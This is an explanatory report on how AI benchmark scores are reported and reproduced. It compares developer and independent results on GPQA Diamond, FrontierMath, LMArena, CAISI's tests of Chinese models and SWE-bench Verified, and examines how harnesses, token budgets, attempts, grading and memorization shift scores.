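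The o3 report has a similar problem. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. A reader could reasonably conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so this was hardly negligence. But the report didn't warn that the easier version might not distinguish between strong models, so few readers would have noticed the problem.

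Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold details of these tests. A sample question could help somebody build a weapon, or end up in the training data of a future model. STREAM allows for this by giving credit when a company explains that the details are sensitive and a third party confirms what the report leaves out. A single sample question, redacted if necessary, would tell readers a lot about a test. Anthropic's report, for example, describes a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons but doesn't make clear whether they test simple facts or complicated planning, and a high score would mean something very different in each case.

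### Standards and their uptake

To improve reporting, several groups have written down what a good report should contain. *Audit Cards* is a checklist for any kind of evaluation. It covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and whether anyone reviewed their work. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They can include this information in an existing report or system card instead of writing a separate document.

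The checklist focuses on information about the evaluators because rules and guidelines mostly omit it. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Eight called for evaluators to disclose things such as how they were selected and paid, and only two called for information about their access and resources. One expert they interviewed said that evaluators leave out background information because, for example, they lack time or believe the technical details are enough. A longer checklist would add to the time pressure, especially for small organisations, and wouldn't stop anyone from giving false answers.

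Governments have concentrated on the tests themselves. In a guide published in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science said third-party evaluators should record why they are running a test and what they expect each benchmark to measure. They should also record any changes to the prompts or marking scheme, the reason for each change and its effect on the results. Readers could then see whether an evaluator had kept adjusting the test until it gave a convenient answer.

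The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US standards agency. It covers only existing tests that software can grade, and it does not explain how to interpret the results. It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and it refers readers elsewhere for most of the detail on testing agents. Much of the work that METR and the government institutes do on dangerous abilities falls into these three areas, so the evaluators whose findings matter most for safety will get limited help from it.

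It is hard to tell whether any of these standards have changed what evaluators publish, because the reports that Reed and colleagues studied predate STREAM, and those in the *Audit Cards* comparison predate that checklist. Both sets of scores are a useful baseline, and someone could score reports from 2026 the same way to see whether they have improved.

Earlier documentation templates have had mixed success. Model cards, proposed in a 2019 paper, are now a fairly standard part of a release, as are system cards. Other templates have seen little use, and Reuel and colleagues suspect that some developers avoid them because they would have to reveal possibly unlawful uses of data. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues write that most templates for reporting evaluations have not been put into practice, partly because filling in another form duplicates work that evaluators have already done.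 Their own system therefore collects most of its information automatically. One field, which records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, relies on developers to volunteer the information. When the researchers published their results in 2026, nobody had filled it in for any of the 635 benchmarks.

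## Developer scores and independent scores compared

The most direct way to check whether developers inflate their scores is to run the same test again. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts can answer but most other people cannot. From the models it had already tested that were released between 2023 and 2025, Epoch took the best performer from each leading developer and compared its own result with the developer's published score. The two scores did not differ significantly for any model.

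In the table, the gap is the developer's score minus Epoch's, in percentage points.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 0.32 |
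| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.88 |

Epoch used a z-test, which divides each gap by the standard error of Epoch's score:

z = (developer's score − Epoch's score) / Epoch's standard error

For GPT-5, z is (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2, or about 0.55. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if only chance separated the two scores. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05, which requires z to be above 1.96 or below −1.96. The largest z was 1.0, for Llama 4 Maverick.

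Epoch also included Mistral Large, but the table leaves it out because Mistral had not published a GPQA score for it. Epoch instead used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

### How much inflation the test could miss

With a standard error of two to three points, this test can reliably detect only large gaps between developer and independent scores. The gap would have had to reach about five points to be statistically significant for a typical model, 3.9 points for Grok 4, and 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1. If a developer had inflated its score by five points, the test would detect it about half the time. It would detect an inflation of two points about one time in eight.

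Combining the models gives a more sensitive test. Six of the seven developers scored themselves higher than Epoch did, and the average gap over all seven is 1.1 points. If Epoch's errors are independent, the standard error of that average is

√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7 ≈ 1.0

This gives a z of about 1.1, which is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points, so any average inflation is probably small.

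That error estimate is rough. Much of Epoch's standard error reflects which questions happen to be in the benchmark, but the developers used the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores about equally. Counting that error therefore inflates the estimate. Ignoring random variation in the developers' runs, as the calculation does, has the opposite effect.

The estimate of error seems too large overall, because the gaps have a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, much less than one would expect from independent errors of two to three points. Treating the seven gaps as a small sample gives a standard error of about 0.4 points for the average gap and a p-value of about 0.02. Developers may therefore score their own models about a point higher on average, or about two questions on GPQA Diamond, though seven models are too few to be confident.

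Developers could gain an advantage of this size honestly, because they know which prompts and settings suit their models. Epoch also considered whether developers had asked each question many times and submitted the most common answer, which can raise a score, but found no evidence of this.

The result may not apply to other benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is public, cheap to run and easy to grade, so a company that published a false score on it would risk being caught. Epoch also treats its own score as correct, so any consistent flaw in how it runs the test would distort all seven comparisons.

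### Why so many public scores disagree

A much larger collection of scores seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues grouped results that different organisations had reported for the same model on the same benchmark with the same scoring method. In 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%), the highest and lowest results differed by more than 5% of the scale, which is five points on a test scored from 0 to 100.

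None of the seven models in Epoch's table would have exceeded it. But a group in *Evaluation Cards* does not have to include the developer, so many of the disagreements may be between third parties. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the reported scores range from 84.7% on the LLM Stats leaderboard to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis, and OpenAI reported neither.

Some comparisons may also involve different models or benchmarks. In samples that Reuel and colleagues checked, their software matched model names with 98.3% accuracy but benchmark names with only 77.4%. In one flagged case, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on a general knowledge test according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, another outside evaluator. Llama 3.2 is a family of models whose largest member is many times the size of its smallest, so the two organisations may well have tested different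 ones.

The threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a mathematics test with 30 questions, two extra correct answers add 6.7 percentage points, enough to flag a group. The highest and lowest scores are also likely to be further apart when more organisations report one.

Settings can produce even larger differences. Batzner and colleagues cite reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The scores differed only because they came from different harnesses, the software used to run the test.

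Reuel and colleagues found a much lower rate of disagreement, 7.2%, across all model-benchmark pairs in the same data with more than one source. This is presumably because most of those pairs have no scoring method in common between organisations, so a divergence can't be flagged. The live version of the collection now lists a 21% rate of disagreement between organisations, but not the number of groups it covers. It also lists diverging scores in 475 of 2,761 groups, or 17%, when the same model is tested under different settings. Disagreement between organisations may therefore be only slightly more common than disagreement between settings, although the two percentages may cover different kinds of benchmark.

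None of these figures shows whether developers or outside evaluators reported the higher score. If developers inflated their scores, those scores would usually be higher than the outside ones, as six of seven were in Epoch's table. But a database could have just as many disagreements if the outside scores were higher half the time.

### False numbers, favourable setups and favourable benchmarks

People who accuse a company of inflating its scores can mean different things. The company might have published a number that its tests never produced. It might have got a real number from a favourable setup, such as a special version of the model or far more computing power than customers would use. Or it might have used fair setups and reported accurate numbers, but only for the benchmarks on which its model did well.

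Rerunning a benchmark can reveal a false score, but only if the evaluator can reproduce the original setup. Otherwise, a lower score might reflect the change in setup. Rerunning the developer's benchmarks can't reveal whether the developer reported only favourable ones, because every reported score could be accurate. To check for this, an evaluator has to run tests that the developer left out.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

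In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. Previous models had solved less than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark, tested the model and found that it solved about 10%.

OpenAI had said in December that the model used a large amount of computing on each problem to get its result. OpenAI's chart also showed a lower score, close to the one Epoch later measured. The o3 that OpenAI released was a different version, tuned for speed and everyday use. Epoch added that OpenAI might have used a better harness, and that the two tests used different sets of problems.

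OpenAI's 25% score seems to reflect a favourable setup rather than a false number, but Epoch couldn't determine whether it was accurate because it didn't test the version OpenAI had used. The 10% score was more useful for choosing a model in April 2025, while the 25% was more useful for predicting what AI would soon be able to do in mathematics.

People were more suspicious because OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only when OpenAI announced o3, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

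The released version of o3 scored much lower, which is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't train o3 on the solutions, since such training would probably have helped the released version too. OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on them is hard for outsiders to check, but Epoch held back some solutions, and a model that had memorized the others should do noticeably worse on the problems with withheld solutions.

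### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model in second place.

Meta's rating was for an "experimental chat version" that it had optimized for conversation. The downloadable version was a different model, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard. LMArena changed its rules for developers and said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the experimental version to appeal to voters.

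The rating came from real votes, but most readers would have assumed that it described the model Meta was releasing. Meta disclosed the difference in small print, so this was a favourable setup with poor disclosure. Meta's GPQA Diamond score for the model it released was within three points of Epoch's, which shows that a company can report one result fairly accurately and mislead people with another in the same launch.

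Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately on LMArena and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before Llama 4's release.

Choosing the highest-rated of many versions raises the rating even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 such versions, chance alone would put the highest rating about two standard errors above the true level on average. Singh and colleagues also found that large companies received much more data from the site than others did, and that training on this data improved a model's results on similar prompts.

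LMArena disputed some of the study's figures and argued that private testing helps developers find out what people prefer. It also pointed out that a model keeps collecting votes after release. These new votes gradually correct a lucky rating, but they don't remove any advantage the chosen version gets from friendliness or long answers. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the outcome.

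### Chinese models tested by CAISI

CAISI, the US government institute, has published detailed comparisons of leading Chinese models with American ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek's own results showed the model performing about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that its performance was closer to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

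CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so the disagreement does not seem to come from false numbers. The table compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6 on all nine of CAISI's benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 |
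| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | −17 |

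DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 score about the same on the science and mathematics tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores much lower on the last three benchmarks, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. When CAISI combined its results, Opus 4.6 came out about 200 points ahead, which means it has three times the odds of solving a given task.

This pattern could come from a favourable choice of benchmarks, but there are other possible causes. PortBench is secret and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained on them, whereas questions from public tests may have been in its training data. The model could also be worse at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions. The hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

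CAISI's choice of benchmarks matters as much as DeepSeek's. It gave equal weight to five subjects, so the abstract puzzles counted for as much as all three mathematics tests together. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop results it disliked, but a fixed selection can still favour one side. Critics have some reason to ask whether this one did, given the agency's aims. The agency has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists ensuring US dominance of international standards among its tasks. Those aims also make CAISI's confirmation of DeepSeek's GPQA score more convincing, because it had little incentive to make a Chinese company look honest.

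CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares another Chinese developer's claims with CAISI's own results. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on standard coding benchmarks. But it disagreed with Z.ai's claim that the model's ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, finding it significantly weaker on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6.

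In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench, with a standard error of about 6, and by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified is public, so secret questions can't explain the whole difference. But Z.ai's claim was about models that process similar amounts of text while working, so CAISI may not have tested it on the same terms.

CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. For its own mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, so an evaluator who used a plain prompt could easily have wrongly concluded that Z.ai had exaggerated its results.

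Z.ai had published no benchmark results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse, so CAISI's results in these three areas could not be compared with developer scores. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2 never refused to help on ten tasks that involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software security flaws.

### Kimi K3 and later releases

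Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much a model's apparent rank can depend on the test. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the model had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking on Arena (formerly LMArena) and beaten the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8.

A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

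These results are compatible with the Arena ranking, because Arena voters choose the more helpful answer and don't judge whether a model can break into a browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was limited to a few tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably don't explain its lower score.

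In the same assessment, the institutes scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench. CAISI had scored it at 21.4% in its earlier report. Largely the same evaluators produced both reports, yet the 2.6-point difference is larger than six of the seven gaps between Epoch's scores and the developers' scores.

Z.ai published hacking results for GLM-5.3, which it released that August. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports Z.ai's figures. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Publishing both results made Z.ai's comparison much more informative, because readers who saw only the CyberGym scores might have thought the two models were equally good at hacking.

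The government tests also offer a partial check on these numbers. Z.ai's release page, *GLM-5.3*, describes the model as more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 on exploitation benchmarks. Its score of 54.4% would be 2.3 to 2.5 times the institutes' scores for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's 78.0% for Mythos 5 is also close to the institutes' average for the best US models, which suggests that Z.ai's setup wasn't unusually easy or hard. Confirming the 54.4% would still require an outsider to test GLM-5.3 itself. Z.ai also reports a 50% improvement on its in-house coding benchmark, which is harder to compare with anyone else's results.

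Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and reported very high scores on third-party benchmarks. Artificial Analysis tested the model at launch, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it beat DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Meta's Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. This result supports Moonshot's general claim but is a looser check than Epoch's comparison on GPQA Diamond, because a model can rank first on a combined index even if its developer has overstated some individual scores by several points.

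## Why the same model gets different scores

In late 2025, the team behind Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. About a week later, the team reported a score of 95% for the same model. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, using a different harness raised the score to 78%, and correcting grading errors raised it to 95%.

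Experiments like this one hold the model fixed and change the conditions, so they can separate causes that are mixed together when two organisations publish different scores.

### Harness and tools

HAL's team used its own harness, CORE-Agent, to test every model the same way. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The table shows the results for four Claude models from before the team corrected the grading.

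| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 is the best of the four models with CORE-Agent and the worst with Claude Code. It solved four fewer tasks with Claude Code, which could be chance, but Opus 4.5 solved 16 more. HAL's team isn't sure why. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. Claude Code was cheaper than CORE-Agent for both Opus models, as Batzner and colleagues point out, so Opus 4.5's higher score did not come from spending more.

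Other experiments found that changing the harness had large effects. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared harnesses built for a particular benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI's models with another. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

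Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how far such effects undermine rankings. They reanalysed nearly 30,000 HAL runs, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses, and estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks the models. With T tasks and H harnesses,

reliability = M / [ M + A / T + B / H + C / (T × H) ]

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. A is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, B is the variance from models suiting particular harnesses, and C is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means that new tasks and harnesses would give the same ranking, and 0 means that the ranking is noise.

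Adding tasks shrinks A and C but does not change B / H. On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, even infinitely many tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for models, but from 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of a model and a harness. A leaderboard can therefore show convincingly that one combination beats another without showing which model is better.

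Most of these benchmarks had results from only two harnesses, so the estimates of agreement between harnesses are rough. Hardy and colleagues put agreement on Online Mind2Web at 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. Agreement was highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.85, even though the order of the four Claude models changed so much there. That figure covers 34 models, many of which probably differ far more in ability than those four.

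### Computing budget

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an agent can use on a task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more.

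A low token limit mostly reduces scores on long tasks, because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time, a stricter measure than the usual 50% time horizon. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

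Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who uses the same low limit for years to keep scores comparable can underestimate both the latest model's ability and the rate of progress.

AISI also changed more than the token limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a harness that summarised earlier steps when the record grew long and let the model submit up to 999 answers. Part of the measured gain may come from the extra submissions, especially on Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test where people would normally get one answer per question.

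More computing doesn't always raise scores. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. However, they used 2025 models, and the high setting for Anthropic's models was only 4,096 tokens, so their result is compatible with AISI's.

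### Number of attempts

Suppose a model solves a task in 40% of single attempts. The chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the model solves the task at least once 92% of the time. It succeeds in at least three of the five attempts 32% of the time, and in all five only 1% of the time. A developer could honestly report any of these figures if it explained which one it was.

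The right choice depends on the use. A hacker who can see whether an attack worked may need only one success, while an airline wants its booking agent to succeed every time. OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs $10, a model with a 40% success rate costs $25 per solved task.

Readers can't calculate the effect of extra attempts from a model's overall benchmark score alone. A model that scores 40% on 100 tasks might have a 40% chance of solving each one, so allowing five attempts per task would raise its score to about 92%. Or it might always solve the same 40 tasks and never the others, so extra attempts would add nothing. Most models fall somewhere in between, so converting a single-attempt score into a multiple-attempt score requires results for each task.

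### Prompts, subsets and grading

Prompts now seem to affect scores on simple tests less than harnesses affect scores on agent tests. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied by a similar amount. Prompts still matter in some cases, such as Z.ai's mathematics prompt, which CAISI tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that on a web-assistance benchmark with instructions not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the correct answer but didn't give it because its confidence was low.

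Leaving out a few tasks usually has little effect. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its computers. Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* calculates that the same exclusion would change GPT-5 mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Even if a model failed all 16 tasks and solved every other one, excluding them would change its score by only 3.2 points. Larger or less random exclusions can matter more, which is one reason the two o3 scores on FrontierMath were hard to compare.

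Corrected grading accounted for 17 points of Opus 4.5's rise on CORE-Bench. The automatic grader had rejected tiny rounding differences and valid but unexpected solutions, and one task had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online. These flaws were hard to notice when the best agents scored around 20%, since weak agents rarely got far enough to expose them. HAL's team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, so its 95% score was comparable only with scores checked the same way. Grading errors can also inflate scores. An early version of the customer-service benchmark tau-bench counted empty responses as successes.

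### Access route and model version

Evaluators often reach a model through a hosting company, and hosts can run the same open-weight model differently. When Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests. The intermediary OpenRouter failed to pass the reasoning setting to one host, so gpt-oss performed the same there at all three reasoning levels. Newer models had more of these problems, which makes it harder for evaluators to publish soon after a release. Epoch counted errors that persisted after three retries as wrong answers, so a more careful evaluation would probably show smaller differences between hosts.

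Even the choice of programming interface can change a model's score. According to Epoch, MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one. OpenAI reports a difference of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from a similar change. Both companies benefit when people use their interfaces, but evaluators can easily check such claims by running the benchmark through both interfaces.

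The model may also change while its name stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without notice, and that intermediaries could serve compressed versions by default. None of the experiments covered here isolates the effect of such changes on scores. The effect is also hard to investigate afterwards, because 98% of the results that Batzner and colleagues collected don't identify the service that ran the model.

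### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a real problem and the code from before the fix. It passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark for flaws.

Developers used the benchmark in launch after launch, but not in the same way.

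| Release | Tasks | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4, average of 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on, average of 25 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort, average of 5 runs |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini onwards | 477 | Average of 4 runs where OpenAI gave details |
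| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line and file tools, average of 10 runs |

Averaging 25 runs instead of 5 makes a score steadier without raising it, and the missing tasks probably change little. Differences in tools and reasoning settings are a bigger problem. For example, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with reasoning off and Opus 4.6 with it on, so the difference between their scores reflects both the new model and the new setting.

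Outside evaluators change their setups too. Epoch upgraded its harness, test environment and token limits in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. Epoch retested key models and removed the older results from its default chart.

That month, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's investigation of the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Many tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One required a function with a particular name, so a working solution that used another name failed.

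About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every fair task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. This limit is approximate, because a model might pass a flawed test by guessing what it checks for, and the tasks OpenAI didn't review may have flaws too.

A model could also remember what a test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled the software release that introduced a setting the test required but the task description didn't mention. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5 had access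 to the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. It doesn't show how much that raised each model's score, and OpenAI published no scores corrected for memorization. The uncertainty also affects CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models, which still included SWE-bench Verified after February. A five-point gap on this benchmark could partly reflect that one model had memorized more of the answers.

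OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80% of the tasks must be passing some broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes, so they can raise scores as well as lower them.

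### A common harness or the best one

Companies put scores side by side in their launch charts, and few readers look up how each company ran the test. One proposal is for third parties to run all the benchmarks in a model release with a common method. Developers would submit a checkpoint at least a week before launch, and the evaluator would commit to publishing the results. If a developer wanted to use its own harness, the evaluator would run the benchmarks with both that harness and the common one, and publish both scores. Evaluators could still update the method, as Europe's car crash-test programme does, if they said which results were no longer comparable.

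This would remove many of the differences in the table above, but verifying that the submitted checkpoint matched the released model would be hard. Companies also benefit from choosing their own setups, so they may not volunteer unless large customers or governments require independent scores before buying.

According to OpenAI's May 2026 guide, GPT-5.5 did better on the company's simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important information from earlier steps as a task gets longer. A common harness without compaction would have made the model look less capable. OpenAI calls avoidable weaknesses like this a measurement failure when the aim is to find out what a model can do.

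The concern is most serious for dangerous abilities. If outsiders with a weak harness report that a model can't complete an attack, their result may falsely reassure people. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance in simulated network attacks by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a score a lower bound.

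The two positions are closer than they appear, because OpenAI accepts common harnesses for comparing models. It praises METR for retesting models when METR changed its evaluation software. But for comparing coding agents, OpenAI suggests its own open-source harness, Codex CLI. Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from Anthropic's harness, so a harness made by one competitor is unlikely to be neutral. OpenAI also asks evaluators to test its own models at least in Codex, which is easier to defend because many customers will use them that way.

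Epoch warns that customising the harness for each model can turn into tuning it to the benchmark, which raises the score without making the model more useful. Outsiders can at least rerun the test if the developer used a public product such as Claude Code or Codex, but not if the harness is private.

Publishing both scores seems the best option where evaluators can afford it. On CORE-Bench, the 42% score was useful to people building on a harness like CORE-Agent, and the 78% score was useful to anyone asking what Opus 4.5 could do. Hardy and colleagues recommend testing each model in several harnesses, and suggest that running fewer tasks could help pay for it. Running all of HAL's benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. They estimate that running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost around $8,100 and still rank the models with a reliability of 0.71.

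## Hands-on tests of new models

Some outside evaluators design their own tests, because rerunning a developer's benchmark can confirm or correct a score but can't cover anything the developer didn't test. Designing a test often means building new tasks, recruiting people to attempt them and reading thousands of pages of records of what the model did.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon describes a model's ability in hours of human work, whereas a benchmark score of 80% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the questions were. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

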